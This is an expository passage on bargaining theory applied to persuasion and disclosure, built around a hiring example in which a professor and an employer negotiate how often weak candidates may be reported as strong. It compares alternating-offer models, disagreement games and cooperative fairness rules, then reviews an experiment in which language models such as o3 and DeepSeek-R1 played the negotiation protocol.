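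With equal discount factors and equilibria that allow no delay, Dutta's bounds on the ratio of the two shares are k₂/(1 + k₁) and (1 + k₂)/k₁. If both costs are 1, either player may get up to twice as much as the other. If both are 10, the shares must lie within 10% of each other. When the costs are very high, the ratio of the shares equals the ratio of the costs, so a player whose cost of conceding is twice the other's gets twice as much. In the second version of the hiring example, a professor with that advantage would get 0.556, with η = 1/3, compared with η = 1/8 when the costs are equal.

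Dutta considers these no-delay equilibria suitable for bargainers who know each other well and would talk their way out of a wasteful standoff. The model also has equilibria with delay, in which bargainers start with extreme demands and soften them over time. Competing commitments therefore need not prevent a deal, though they are most likely to when neither side can back down.

### When the professor's commitment leaks

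The employer's threat would matter less if the professor's promise were also unreliable. A professor who secretly rewrites reports makes the most honest rules impossible to keep, as the earlier calculation with partial commitment showed. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study another kind of unreliability, in which the sender carries out the promised investigation honestly but can then secretly run more tests and show only the results it likes.

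Drug companies, for example, must register certain clinical trials and report the results, but some conceal or delay the findings of later trials. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 trials due to report results to the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that about 41% met the one-year deadline.

If the receiver knows how many extra tests the sender can run, the sender can prove that nothing is hidden by running that many uninformative tests and showing all the results. Secret tests can therefore reduce the sender's payoff only when the receiver doesn't know the number, and only if the best rule under full commitment sometimes leaves the receiver with a belief that further good news could shift in the sender's favor.

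The hiring example meets this condition. At η = 1/2, a "strong" report already gets the candidate hired, so better evidence adds nothing. A "weak" report means the candidate is certainly weak, so no honest test can help. The professor can therefore still get 2/3 in equilibrium. The nearly honest rules that come out of alternating offers have the same property, because they also give "weak" reports only to weak candidates.

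A third action changes this. Suppose the employer can also offer a junior job, which is worth 2 to the professor, while a senior job is worth 3. As in Dai and colleagues' example, the employer offers the senior job if it thinks the probability that the candidate is strong is above 2/3, no job if it is below 1/3, and the junior job otherwise. If one third of the candidates are strong, a fully committed professor would say nothing and every candidate would get a junior job. But a professor who can test candidates in secret will reveal the strong ones to get them senior jobs. The employer then has reason to think less of candidates the professor says nothing about, and may stop offering them even junior jobs. If the employer is uncertain enough about how many tests the professor can run, no equilibrium gives the professor the payoff from full commitment.

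## What changes if the players choose how to act after each rejection?

If the players choose how to act after each rejection, the bargaining can have many equilibria instead of one, some with long delays. In the hiring example, the additional deals favour the professor. The models in this section replace the fixed policy that has so far followed a rejection with a disagreement game, which the players play before the next offer.

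### Threats chosen before the talks

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's earlier bargaining model by letting the players choose the default. Each player first chooses a threat, and the two threats together determine what both get if they fail to agree. The players must carry out their threats in that case, so credibility isn't an issue.

In the hiring example, this model gives the same default that Lin and colleagues assume. When the payoffs add up to a fixed total, Nash's solution gives the professor half the total plus half the difference between the professor's disagreement payoff and the employer's. The employer therefore wants a threat that makes this difference as small as possible. A strong hire adds 1 to both payoffs, which leaves the difference unchanged, while a weak hire increases the difference by 2. The employer can't do better than to threaten to hire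 nobody, which makes both disagreement payoffs 0 whatever the professor does.

In the second version of the example, where a strong hire is worth 1.5 to the employer, the professor needs a threat too. Honest reports would let the employer hire only strong candidates and gain 0.5 more than the professor from each hire. The professor therefore threatens to report nothing useful, the employer threatens to hire nobody, and both again get 0.

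### A union that can strike

Later models let the players choose how to act during the talks instead of before them. *A letter to the editor on wage bargaining* (Haller and Holden, 1990) and *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents* (Fernandez and Glazer, 1991) study a union and a firm that take turns proposing a new wage. After each rejection, the union decides whether to strike for that period. If it strikes, both sides get nothing for that period. Otherwise, the workers keep working at the old wage.

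Suppose the firm and the union have 1 to divide in each period, the old wage gives the union 0.5, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. If the union's strike plan is fixed in advance, the indifference conditions from the alternating-offer game give a single wage for each plan.

| When the union strikes | Union's share if it makes the first offer |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.500 |
| After every rejection | 0.526 |
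| Only after the firm rejects the union's offer | 0.763 |

The last plan works best because it makes refusing an offer expensive for the firm but not for the union, whose members keep earning the old wage when the union refuses.

A union that is free to choose must still be willing to strike after a rejection. It will be willing if both sides expect that backing down would leave it with only the old wage from then on, because striking for one period and then getting the firm's next offer is worth 0.663 to the union, while backing down is worth 0.5. There is also an equilibrium in which the wage stays at 0.5, nobody expects a strike, and the union never calls one. Fernandez and Glazer showed that in some equilibria the union strikes for several periods before an agreement, even though both sides are rational and have all the relevant information.

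Commitment can remove this ambiguity. *Wage bargaining with discount rates varying in time under exogenous strike decisions* (Ozkardas and Rusinowska, 2012) describes a 1994 result by Steinar Holden that there is only one equilibrium if the union commits to striking for two periods unless the sides agree sooner.

### The general model

Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, replaced the strike decision with any one-shot game between two players, called the disagreement game. The players bargain over a surplus of 1 that arrives in every period. Player 1 makes offers in odd periods and player 2 in even ones. If the responder accepts, the agreed split applies from then on. If the responder refuses, they play the disagreement game for that period's payoffs, and then the responder makes a counter-offer. The players can't contract on their moves in the disagreement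 game.

Busch and Wen assume that

- the disagreement game has at least one Nash equilibrium
- the worst payoff that each player can be held to in that game is 0
- the two disagreement payoffs never add up to more than 1, so agreement is at least as good as disagreement
- both players can see everything that happened earlier, including the probabilities with which they randomised

They also make technical assumptions about the sets of actions and payoffs, which hold, for example, if the players choose from finitely many actions and can use a public random draw to coordinate.

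Their first result concerns players who can't choose. Suppose the players must follow a given list of disagreement actions, which can differ from period to period. Let u₁(t) and u₂(t) be the payoffs this list gives them in period t if they still haven't agreed. Player 1's opening offer then gives player 1 the share

b₁ = 1/(1 + δ) + (1 − δ) · [−u₂(1) + δu₁(2) − δ²u₂(3) + δ³u₁(4) − …]

and player 2 accepts it at once. Every equilibrium gives the players these payoffs. The first term is Rubinstein's share, and the rest adjusts it for what the players earn while they disagree. Only the responder's payoff in each period appears, because it determines how attractive refusing is.

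Accepting an offer ends the game, so nobody can punish a player for accepting, and a responder takes any offer at least as good as refusing. This makes the outcome unique when the payoffs after a refusal are fixed, because past behaviour can't affect them. In the disagreement game, however, the players' actions can depend on what happened before, so the value of refusing can as well.

### Two prisoner's dilemmas

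Busch and Wen illustrate the difference with two disagreement games, both of them prisoner's dilemmas. Each pair of payoffs lists player 1 first.

| What the players do | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | −0.2, 0.6 | −1.1, 0.9 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.9, −1.1 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the players defect after every rejection, both get 0 while they disagree. Player 1's opening share is then 1/(1 + δ), or 0.526 at δ = 0.9. This is an equilibrium in both games.

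The first game has another equilibrium, which is much worse for player 1:

1. If player 2 refuses an offer, player 1 cooperates while player 2 defects. Player 2 earns 0.6 that period, and player 1 earns −0.2.
2. Player 1 could earn 0 by defecting instead. To prevent this, player 2 raises the next offer by 0.2 × (1 − δ)/δ if player 1 cooperated. This is just enough to make up for the loss.
3. If player 2 ever fails to pay this compensation, both players go back to defecting after every refusal and to Rubinstein's shares.

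Refusing is now worth more to player 2, so player 1 has to offer more from the start. Player 1's opening share falls to 0.6/(1 + δ), which is 0.316 at δ = 0.9. Player 2 accepts immediately, so player 1 never has to cooperate at a loss. At δ = 0.9, the compensation would be only 0.022 per period, and player 2 would rather pay it than return to Rubinstein's shares. In this example, player 2 has that preference for any δ above about 0.58.

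The same arrangement fails in the second game. Player 2 can earn 0.9 if player 1 cooperates alone, but player 1 would then gain 1.1 by defecting, so player 2 would have to give up more in compensation than it gains. Mutual cooperation doesn't help either, because it gives player 2 only 0.4 and player 1 would gain 0.5 by defecting. The players therefore defect after every rejection, and Rubinstein's shares are the only equilibrium outcome. Small changes to the payoffs don't affect this result.

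### The test

The test that separates the two games compares what one player gains with what the other gives up. For player 2, Busch and Wen define

w₂ = the maximum, over all outcomes of the disagreement game, of (player 2's payoff − what player 1 could gain by deviating)

and they define w₁ in the same way with the players swapped. There is a single equilibrium outcome exactly when w₁ and w₂ are both 0. Otherwise, if the players are patient enough, player 1's opening share can be as low as (1 − w₂)/(1 + δ) or as high as (1 + δw₁)/(1 + δ). In the first prisoner's dilemma, both w₁ and w₂ are 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so at δ = 0.9 the opening share can be anywhere from 0.316 to 0.716.

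In ordinary repeated games, the players can reward a costly action over many later periods. Here, the next offer must provide the whole reward because it ends the game. Whatever player 1 receives in that offer comes directly out of player 2's share, so the test subtracts one amount from the other.

When there are several equilibria, some involve delay. Until a set date, each proposer demands the whole surplus and the responder refuses. A player who makes a reasonable offer before then triggers the equilibrium that is worst for that player. In the first prisoner's dilemma, patient players could even cooperate forever without reaching an agreement. Each would get 0.4, which is less than half the surplus but more than the 0.3 or so that each gets in their worst equilibrium. Shortening the time between offers doesn't remove such delays, because how much value the players can lose by waiting depends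 on the disagreement payoffs.

### Testing the hiring example

To apply the test to the professor and the employer, suppose new candidates arrive in every round of the talks. After a rejection, the professor reports on that round's candidates without any commitment, and the employer decides whom to hire. If the two agree on a misreport rate, it applies to all later candidates. As usual, δ is 0.9.

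| What they do after a rejection | Who benefits | Benefit | What the other side could gain by deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The professor reports honestly and the employer follows | Employer | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The employer hires everyone | Professor | 1 | 1/3 |

Honest reporting fails the test. It gives the employer 1/3 per candidate, but the professor could call everyone strong and earn 1 instead of 1/3. No other way of reporting and hiring passes either. If the report most likely to lead to a hire does so with probability h, the professor can get h by using that report for everyone. The two sides' payoffs add up to at most 2h/3, so the employer's payoff minus the professor's temptation is at most 2h/3 − h, which is never positive.

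Hiring everyone passes easily, because the professor gains 1 and the employer could save only 1/3 by refusing to hire. The difference, 2/3, is all the two sides have to share, so the employer gets nothing in its worst equilibrium.

In that equilibrium, both sides propose η = 1/2. If the employer demands more honesty, the professor refuses and the employer hires everyone in that round, at a loss of 1/3 per candidate. The professor then offers η = 4/9 in the next round, which exactly makes up for the loss. If the employer didn't hire everyone, the professor offers η = 1/2 instead. The employer gets 0 on average either way, so it has no reason to refuse to hire everyone. The professor offers 4/9 after the employer hires everyone because otherwise the players would return to the nearly honest deal from the model with a fixed default.

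Every rate between the two extremes can also be an equilibrium outcome. If the professor asks for too much, the players switch to the nearly honest deal, and if the employer asks for too much, the players switch to η = 1/2.

| Version of the example and first proposer | η with a fixed default | η when the players choose |
|---|---|---|
| First version, professor | 0.05 | about 0.05 to 0.50 |
| First version, employer | 0 | 0 to 0.50 |
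| Second version, professor | 0.158 | 0.158 to 0.75 |
| Second version, employer | 0.092 | 0.092 to 0.75 |

Long delays are also possible. With δ = 0.99, the two sides could reject each other's offers for 60 rounds, with nobody hired, before settling close to η = 1/2. The professor would wait because offering a quick deal would lead to nearly full disclosure, which is worth less to the professor than the delayed deal.

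### How well the model fits

The most important difference is that hiring in the protocol of Lin and colleagues starts only after the talks end. If the two sides chose their actions freely at that point, no later offer could compensate the employer for hiring weak candidates, so the deal would be the same as with the fixed default. The additional equilibria therefore require hiring to continue during the talks, as it might when a university and a regular employer renegotiate a grading policy.

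Busch and Wen also let the players divide the surplus in any way, whereas in the first version of the hiring example the employer can never get more than 1/3. Busch and Wen's argument still guarantees the professor at least 0.351 as proposer, compared with 0.367 under the fixed default, so an equilibrium that favoured the employer could raise the employer's payoff only slightly. This difference doesn't matter in the second version at δ = 0.9 because the limit doesn't affect the offers.

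Houba (1997), in *The policy bargaining model*, studied players who bargain over joint policies. This is close to the hiring example, where the professor and the employer bargain over how to report and hire, and make the same decisions separately when they disagree. According to Houba and Wen (2007), in *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model*, his analysis covers sets of agreements whose frontier consists of several straight segments instead of one. Houba and Wen allow sets of almost any shape, as long as one player can always gain something when the other gives something up. The first version of the hiring example violates even this condition at full disclosure, because the professor can't give the employer anything more.

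Without commitment, the employer can't see the professor's reporting rule. It sees only the reports and perhaps how the new hires turn out, which makes honest reporting even harder to reward. But the professor can easily see whether the employer hired everyone, so the equilibria that favour the professor don't depend on whether the employer can see the reporting rule.

### When one side is more patient

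Unequal patience creates another reason for delay. Houba and Wen (2006), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model with Different Time Preferences*, show that both players can sometimes gain by waiting, whereas in most bargaining models waiting only wastes value. They gain because the impatient player can take more now and leave more for the patient player later. An agreement in their model fixes the same split for every later period, so the players can make this trade only by delaying agreement.

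For example, suppose the professor has a discount factor of 0.8 and the employer 0.95. An immediate agreement on η = 0.2 gives the professor 0.467 and the employer 0.2. If the employer instead hires everyone for one round and they then agree on full disclosure, the professor gets

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.467

and the employer gets

0.05 × (−1/3) + 0.95 × 1/3 = 0.3

The professor is no worse off, and the employer gets 50% more. A contract that allowed everyone to be hired at first and required full disclosure later would have the same result without disagreement.

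Letting the players choose how to act after each rejection caused a long dispute about the strike model. According to Ozkardas and Rusinowska, Wilko Bolt found in 1995 that the union's plan to strike only after the firm rejects its offer is an equilibrium only if the union is no more patient than the firm. Houba and Wen trace the problem to the assumption that continued disagreement can never give the players more than an immediate agreement could. This assumption is true when the players are equally patient, but may not hold when one is more patient than the other.

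The mistake can be large. In one of Houba and Wen's examples, the impatient player has a discount factor of 0.8, and a formula from earlier work puts that player's worst equilibrium payoff at 0.278. Houba and Wen's equations give 0.144 if the other player's discount factor is 0.95. The patient player can hold out for more because refusing an excessive demand may lead to two extra periods of disagreement that benefit both players before the next serious offer.

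### What a fixed default buys

With a fixed default, the model has a single predicted outcome, and equally patient players agree immediately. This is also true if the default payoffs change from round to round, as long as neither player can change them in response to what the other did.

Without a fixed default, theory predicts only a range of deals, and the nearly honest deal is at or very near the end that is best for the employer. An employer that keeps hiring during the talks therefore can't count on that deal just because it makes every other offer. It would also have to make sure the professor expects it to stop hiring after each rejection.

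## Do the standard fairness rules pick the same disclosure commitment?

The standard fairness rules don't all pick the same commitment. In the first version of the hiring example, two of the three best-known rules lead to full disclosure, while the third lets the professor describe one in six weak candidates as strong. All three come from cooperative bargaining theory, which selects an agreement using conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, without describing how the parties negotiate.

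Nash saw the use of axioms as one of two ways to solve a bargaining problem, the other being to model the negotiation itself. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues call the two approaches complementary. Real talks rarely follow the exact procedure in a model. Axioms apply to any procedure, but they don't show which set of axioms suits which talks. Binmore and colleagues treat both approaches as ways to predict what rational bargainers will agree on, and say that this kind of theory has little to do with what a just agreement would be. The common name "fairness rule" is therefore loose.

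### Nash's product

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, describes a negotiation by the set of payoff pairs the players can reach, measured as gains over no deal. The set must be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This holds if the players can choose between two deals by lottery. The set must also be compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its edge.

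He then places four conditions on the solution:

- No other available deal gives both players more.
- If the set looks the same when the players swap places, they gain equally.
- If some deals become unavailable but the solution is not one of them, the solution stays the same.
- Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change which deal is the solution.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. It picks the deal with the highest product of the two gains. In the first version of the hiring example, that product is

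(1 + 2η)/3 × (1 − 2η)/3 = (1 − 4η²)/9

which is highest at η = 0, full disclosure. In the second version, where a strong hire is worth 1.5 to the employer, the product is (1 + 2η)(1.5 − 2η)/9. It is highest at η = 0.125, where each side gets 0.417.

The first version also shows how Nash's proof works. The fourth condition lets us multiply both payoffs by 3, so that full disclosure gives each side 1 and no deal gives the two sides more than 2 in total. We then add hypothetical deals to make the set symmetric, including some in which the employer gets more than the professor, still with no total above 2. By the first two conditions, the solution for this larger set is 1 each. Removing the hypothetical deals leaves full disclosure available, so by the third condition it is still the solution.

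Under Nash's rule, the employer therefore loses nothing by being unable to get more than half of the total. Some people would object to this because full disclosure gives the employer its best possible payoff, while the professor gets only half of theirs.

### Equal fractions of the best case

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced Nash's condition about unavailable deals and again found a unique solution. Under their condition, if the set of deals grows while one player's best possible gain stays the same, the other player must not end up with less.

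Nash's rule can violate this condition. Suppose two players can reach gains of (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) or (1, 0), or any lottery over these and no deal. Nash's rule gives each of them 0.75. If a deal worth (1, 0.7) is added, it has the highest product of gains, so Nash's rule picks it and the second player's gain drops to 0.7. This happens even though the new deal raises the most the second player could get at every positive gain of the first player.

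The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of their maximum gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the first version of the hiring example, the professor could get at most 2/3 and the employer at most 1/3, so the rule gives the professor twice as much as the employer. Dividing the total of 2/3 in this ratio gives the professor 4/9 and the employer 2/9, with η = 1/6, which is two thirds of the maximum for each.

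In the second version, the professor's best case is 5/6 and the employer's is 1/2. At η = 0.281, the professor gets 0.521 and the employer gets 0.313, so each gets five eighths of their best case.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is awkward too, because its result can depend on deals that nobody would make. Suppose a law banned misreport rates above 1/4. In the first version, the professor's best case would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rate would fall from 1/6 to 1/10, even though 1/6 would still be legal. The rate under Nash's rule would stay the same. Whether the law should affect the rate depends on whether a concession counts for more when the party making it could have hoped for a lot.

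### Equal gains

The simplest rule gives both sides the same gain over the default and makes that gain as large as possible. It is one of the rules that divide the gains in a fixed proportion, which Kalai (1977) studied in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. In the hiring example, it picks η = 0 in the first version and η = 0.125 in the second, as Nash's rule does.

The two rules agree here only because changing η moves payoff from one side to the other one for one. If the employer's payoffs were all twice as large, Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would each give the same misreport rates as before, but the equal-gains rule would let the professor misreport more to equalize their gains.

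| Rule | η, first version | η, second version | η, second version with the employer's payoffs doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Equal gains | 0 | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.167 | 0.281 | 0.281 |

In the last column, each rule picks a different commitment. Whether the doubling should matter depends on what the payoffs measure. If both sides' payoffs are in dollars, the employer gains twice as much, and an equal division of dollars makes sense. If the numbers only describe each side's own preferences, their scale is arbitrary, so the two sides' gains can't be compared. Nash took the second view. In his example of two people who barter, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but this doesn't mean that Bill did better.

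It may also be impossible for a deal to give both players equal gains. Suppose a hire were worth 2 to the professor in the first version. The professor would then gain at least twice as much as the employer from any deal, so their gains would be equal only if they made no deal. The usual theory avoids this by assuming that players can discard payoff. To equalize gains, the professor would then have to accept full disclosure and destroy half of its gain, which would benefit neither player.

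### Why alternating offers lead to Nash's outcome

The alternating-offer protocol gives a reason to prefer Nash's rule as a prediction. In both versions of the example, as the risk of breakdown becomes small, both sides' proposals approach the rate that Nash's rule picks. This is a case of a general result that Binmore and colleagues published in 1986, and the equilibrium conditions show why it holds.

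Suppose the professor's proposal gives the professor p and the employer e, while the employer's proposal gives them p′ and e′. If breakdown is worth 0 to both, each responder is indifferent when

- e = δ · e′
- p′ = δ · p

Multiplying the first equation by p and the second by e′ shows that p · e and p′ · e′ both equal δ · p · e′. The two proposals therefore have the same Nash product. Moving from one to the other multiplies one side's payoff by δ and divides the other side's by δ.

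Along the edge of a convex set, the product rises to a single peak and then falls, so two different deals with the same product must lie on opposite sides of the peak. In the second version with δ = 0.9, the proposals are η = 0.158 and η = 0.092. Both have a product of 0.1731, and the product peaks between them, reaching 0.1736 at η = 0.125. As δ approaches 1, the two proposals move together, so both approach the peak.

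This argument needs a small change for the first version. The employer would like to propose something better for itself than full disclosure but can't, so the professor is not quite indifferent and the products differ slightly (0.110 and 0.111 at δ = 0.9). The professor's proposal still approaches full disclosure as δ approaches 1.

The result depends on both sides facing the same pressure to agree. If that pressure is impatience, the survey by Binmore and colleagues shows that, in the limit as offers follow each other more quickly, each player's share is proportional to the other player's discount rate. An employer whose discount rate was five thirds of the professor's would settle for η = 0.281 in the second version, exactly the Kalai-Smorodinsky rate. An observer who saw only that deal could not tell whether the two sides had compared their best cases or the employer was more impatient.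 In the protocol of Lin and colleagues, a breakdown ends the talks for both sides at once, so this difference in pressure can't arise.

Other bargaining procedures lead to other fairness rules. In Dutta's model of competing commitments, when the penalty for conceding is very large, the shares match one of Kalai's proportional solutions, and the penalties and the players' patience set the proportion. Dutta also cites a 2020 result by Hu and Rocheteau, in which the surplus is divided into many small parts and the players make alternating offers over one part at a time. As the number of parts grows, the outcome approaches Kalai's solution instead of Nash's. A professor and an employer might therefore reach a different kind of deal if they negotiated separately over each group of graduates than if they settled one policy for everyone.

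### Joint commitment

Lin and colleagues want to use cooperative rules to solve persuasion problems directly. They look for a joint commitment, which consists of a reporting rule for the sender and an action rule for the receiver. A solution must differ from the default, and neither side would revise its rule after seeing the other's.

Which pairs count as joint commitments depends on how the two sides revise. If neither side ever revises, every pair counts. If each side always switches to its best reply, the hiring example has no joint commitment. When the employer hires everyone called strong, the professor's best reply is to call everybody strong, and the employer's best reply to that is to hire nobody. The process can stop only where the employer hires nobody, which is the default that the definition excludes. This is the cheap-talk problem again, because a side that is free to revise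 has not committed to anything. A useful joint commitment therefore needs a bargaining rule to select it and something to hold both sides to it.

### From a payoff pair back to a reporting rule

Lin and colleagues connect the two theories by proving a lemma that a persuasion problem can be reduced to a bargaining game in polynomial time. They assume that at least one pair of rules gives both sides more than the default, which excludes cases such as the earlier one with 60% strong candidates.

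The proof has three steps:

1. Collect all the payoff pairs that the two sides can produce, and use the default payoffs as the disagreement point.
2. Apply a bargaining solution, such as Nash's, to get a target payoff pair.
3. Search for a reporting rule φ and an action rule π that produce the target. The proof describes this search as a convex problem, which a computer can solve efficiently.

The description in the third step is wrong as it stands. The chance that the receiver takes action a in state s is the sum over reports σ of φ(σ | s) · π(a | σ), so the payoffs depend on products of the two unknowns, φ and π. Averaging two solutions therefore may not give another solution, as it would in a convex problem.

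Suppose the target is 1/3 for each side. The professor could report honestly while the employer hires everyone called "strong". They could also swap the words, so that the professor calls strong candidates "weak" and the employer hires everyone called "weak". Both arrangements meet the target. But if each side's strategy is averaged across the two, the professor picks a word at random and the employer hires half of the candidates whatever the word, so the professor gets 1/2 and the employer gets −1/6.

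The lemma survives with a change of variables. Instead of searching for φ and π separately, search for

x(a | s) = Σ_σ φ(σ | s) · π(a | σ)

which is the probability of each action in each state. Each side's payoff is then Σ μ₀(s) · x(a | s) · r(s, a), summed over states and actions, with r standing for that side's own payoff. This is linear in x, and the only other requirements are that the probabilities are not negative and add up to 1 in each state. Computers solve linear problems of this kind in polynomial time. To turn the answer back into rules, the sender recommends action a in state s with probability x(a | s), and the receiver follows.

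In the first version of the hiring example, let h be the chance that a strong candidate gets hired and w the chance that a weak one does. The professor gets (h + 2w)/3 and the employer (h − 2w)/3. Setting these equal to the Kalai-Smorodinsky payoffs of 4/9 and 2/9 gives h = 1 and w = 1/6, so the professor recommends every strong candidate and one weak candidate in six.

The same variables also make the target practical to compute. The equal-gains rule requires solving one linear program, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule requires three, one for each side's best case and one for the deal. Nash's product is not linear, but its logarithm has a single peak, and standard methods can approach that peak as closely as needed.

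With two actions, any deal that gives the receiver at least its default payoff also satisfies obedience, but with three or more, such a deal can still require the receiver to follow a recommendation it would rather ignore. The lemma allows this because it assumes that both sides are bound. If the receiver is free to disobey, the obedience inequalities must be added, but they are also linear, so the problem remains easy to solve.

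The lemma doesn't help choose a bargaining solution, because it works equally well for η = 0 and η = 1/6. Lin and colleagues name fairness as an advantage of their framework and use Nash's product as their example, but the other two rules could equally be called fair.

It also doesn't remove the difficulty that motivates the paper, that persuading a far-sighted receiver over many steps is NP-hard. The lemma covers a single decision, or the same decision repeated, and its linear problem has one unknown for each action in each state. A plan for a long sequence may need separate instructions for every possible history. With two possible observations per step, 50 steps produce about 10¹⁵ histories. Binding the receiver for the whole sequence can help, because the two sides then only need to agree on how often the receiver takes each action in each situation, and don't have to check obedience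 along the way. That gain comes from the receiver's commitment, not from the choice of bargaining rule, so the original difficulty returns if the receiver can stop cooperating partway through.

### When the set of deals has the right shape

Nash's theorem requires a convex and compact set of payoffs, which a persuasion problem doesn't guarantee by itself. Aköz and Samsonov prove that the payoffs from obedient disclosure rules form a convex and compact set if the receiver follows every recommendation that is at least as good for it as any other action. Obedience imposes a finite list of linear inequalities on the probabilities of the recommendations, and the payoffs are linear in those probabilities, so the set has flat sides and includes its boundary. The receiver doesn't bargain in their model, but the argument also works if it does.

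The assumption about ties matters most for the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Without it, the professor could approach 2/3 but never reach it, so there would be no best case for the rule to use as a benchmark. The usual assumption that the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favor isn't enough when several senders want a tie broken in different ways, so Aköz and Samsonov assume that the receiver follows the agreed rule's recommendation.

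They describe the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as efficient in every problem of this kind and warn that Nash's may not be. But Nash's solution is efficient whenever every bargainer has positive weight and some deal benefits them all, since any change that helped one without hurting another would raise the product it maximizes. The claim about Kalai-Smorodinsky can fail with three bargainers. Suppose two students compete for one job, and their professor is happy if either gets it. The employer thinks each student has a 30% chance of being right for the job, with a 40% chance that neither is. It wants to make the right choice, so without information it hires nobody. One disclosure rule could get a favoured student hired 90% of the time, and another could ensure that one of the two was always hired. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution therefore requires gains in the ratio 0.9 : 0.9 : 1. But the professor's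 gain is always the sum of the students' gains, so all three must gain nothing. Nash's solution gives each student a 50% chance and the professor a certain hire.

### Endorsements as a fair deal between senders

Aköz and Samsonov find one setting in which all three rules agree. In it, the receiver selects one of n agents or nobody, each agent may or may not be the right choice, and every agent would rather see a rival selected than nobody. An endorsement rule always recommends the right agent when there is one, and may still recommend someone when there isn't.

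If the agents' payoffs and prior chances are symmetric, Nash's rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and equal gains all lead to the payoffs of the same symmetric endorsement rule. When nobody is the right choice, it endorses each agent with probability

x(1 − μ₀)/(n · x₀ · μ₀)

or 1/n if that is smaller. Here μ₀ is the prior chance that nobody is right, x is what the receiver gains from correctly selecting an agent, and x₀ is what it gains from correctly selecting nobody. The rules agree because an efficient deal between identical agents leaves them nothing to disagree about. In the election described earlier, with the Centrists in the place of "nobody", the formula gives 0.2/(2 × 0.8) = 1/8, the probability that the expert used.

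With a single agent and the numbers from the first hiring example, the formula gives (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, which is the professor's preferred misreport rate. An endorsement rule is fair only among the senders, and it leaves the receiver only just willing to follow the recommendation.

Another attraction of endorsement rules is that no agent would want to undermine them by revealing more after the recommendation. The endorsed agent has already won, and the other agents prefer that agent winning to nobody winning. Aköz and Samsonov prove that, in this setting, only endorsement rules have this property.

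Aköz and Samsonov also describe the election agreement as stable in this way, but the election doesn't fit the setting, because Left and Right would each rather lose to the Centrists than to each other. After the expert endorses Left, there is a 50% chance that the Centrists are the best party. If Right could reveal the truth at that point, the Centrists would win half the time, and Right's expected payoff would rise from 0 to 0.5. The agreement therefore holds only if Left and Right are both bound to stay silent after the expert has spoken.

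## What did the language-model experiment on this protocol find?

When language models played the protocol with alternating roles, the side that made the final offer earned between 0.36 and 0.49 on average, out of a total of 2/3. When only the sender could propose, the sender earned almost all of it. Lin and colleagues conclude that alternating offers lead to fairer deals, but their published figures fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that the side that won the opening coin flip usually got its favourite rule at once.

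### The settings

Lin and colleagues wanted the models to solve the game, not to imitate people. Their prompt told each model that it was a rational and self-interested player, that it cared only about its own payoff, and that it would always choose the better of two strategies, however small the difference. They wrote 87 settings and ran each one 12 times per model. The settings differ in

- the task, which is either dividing money or negotiating over disclosure
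- the length of the talks, either one round or several
- the choice of first proposer, by coin flip or by the experimenters
- what happens after a rejection in the longer talks, where the players either swap roles or keep them
- what the prompt says about the future in the one-round talks, where the players will never meet again, may meet again in the same roles, or may meet again in alternating roles
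- the story, such as splitting coins, grading students or selling products, with a purely mathematical version for comparison

The money settings come in two forms. In one, the players can divide a sum of 1 in any way. In the other, the proposer picks a number x between 0 and 1/2 and gets (1 + 2x)/3, while the responder gets (1 − 2x)/3. These are the payoffs from the hiring example, with the proposer as the professor.

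Of the 87 settings, 72 are about money. Nine have a single round of talks over disclosure, and six have several rounds. Only three of those six use alternating roles, so the test of the full protocol consists of 36 runs per model.

### Choosing the models

Lin and colleagues used the 62 settings for which they had a theoretical solution to decide which models to trust. For each of these settings, they compared the solution with the average payoff of the final proposer, the side whose turn it was to propose when the talks ended. They measured the match by the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the paired values lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

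| Model | Type | Correlation with theory |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | Reasoning | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Chat | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 0.28 |

The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, passed. Lin and colleagues then used them for the six settings with no agreed solution, which were the longer talks over disclosure.

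The screening barely tested alternating offers. In 54 of the 62 settings, the listed solution gives the proposer everything available, as in the ultimatum game. Only eight settings have alternating roles, and all eight are about money. A model could do well overall by learning that proposers should be greedy and responders should give in.

Some of the listed solutions are also doubtful. In three of the one-round disclosure settings, a coin flip decides who makes the only offer, and the listed solution gives the proposer 2/3. But a receiver who proposes can get at most 1/3, so the average over many coin flips should be 1/2. In these settings o3 averaged 0.52, 0.39 and 0.53, which Lin and colleagues counted as falling short of 2/3.

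### The main results

For the longer talks over disclosure, o3 produced these average payoffs for the final proposer, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Story | Alternating roles | Sender always proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 0.49 (0.17) | 0.66 (0.00) |
| Grading students | 0.47 (0.17) | 0.64 (0.06) |
| Selling products | 0.36 (0.10) | 0.66 (0.00) |

Every run ended in agreement. Grading students is the hiring example itself, and the other two stories have the same structure.

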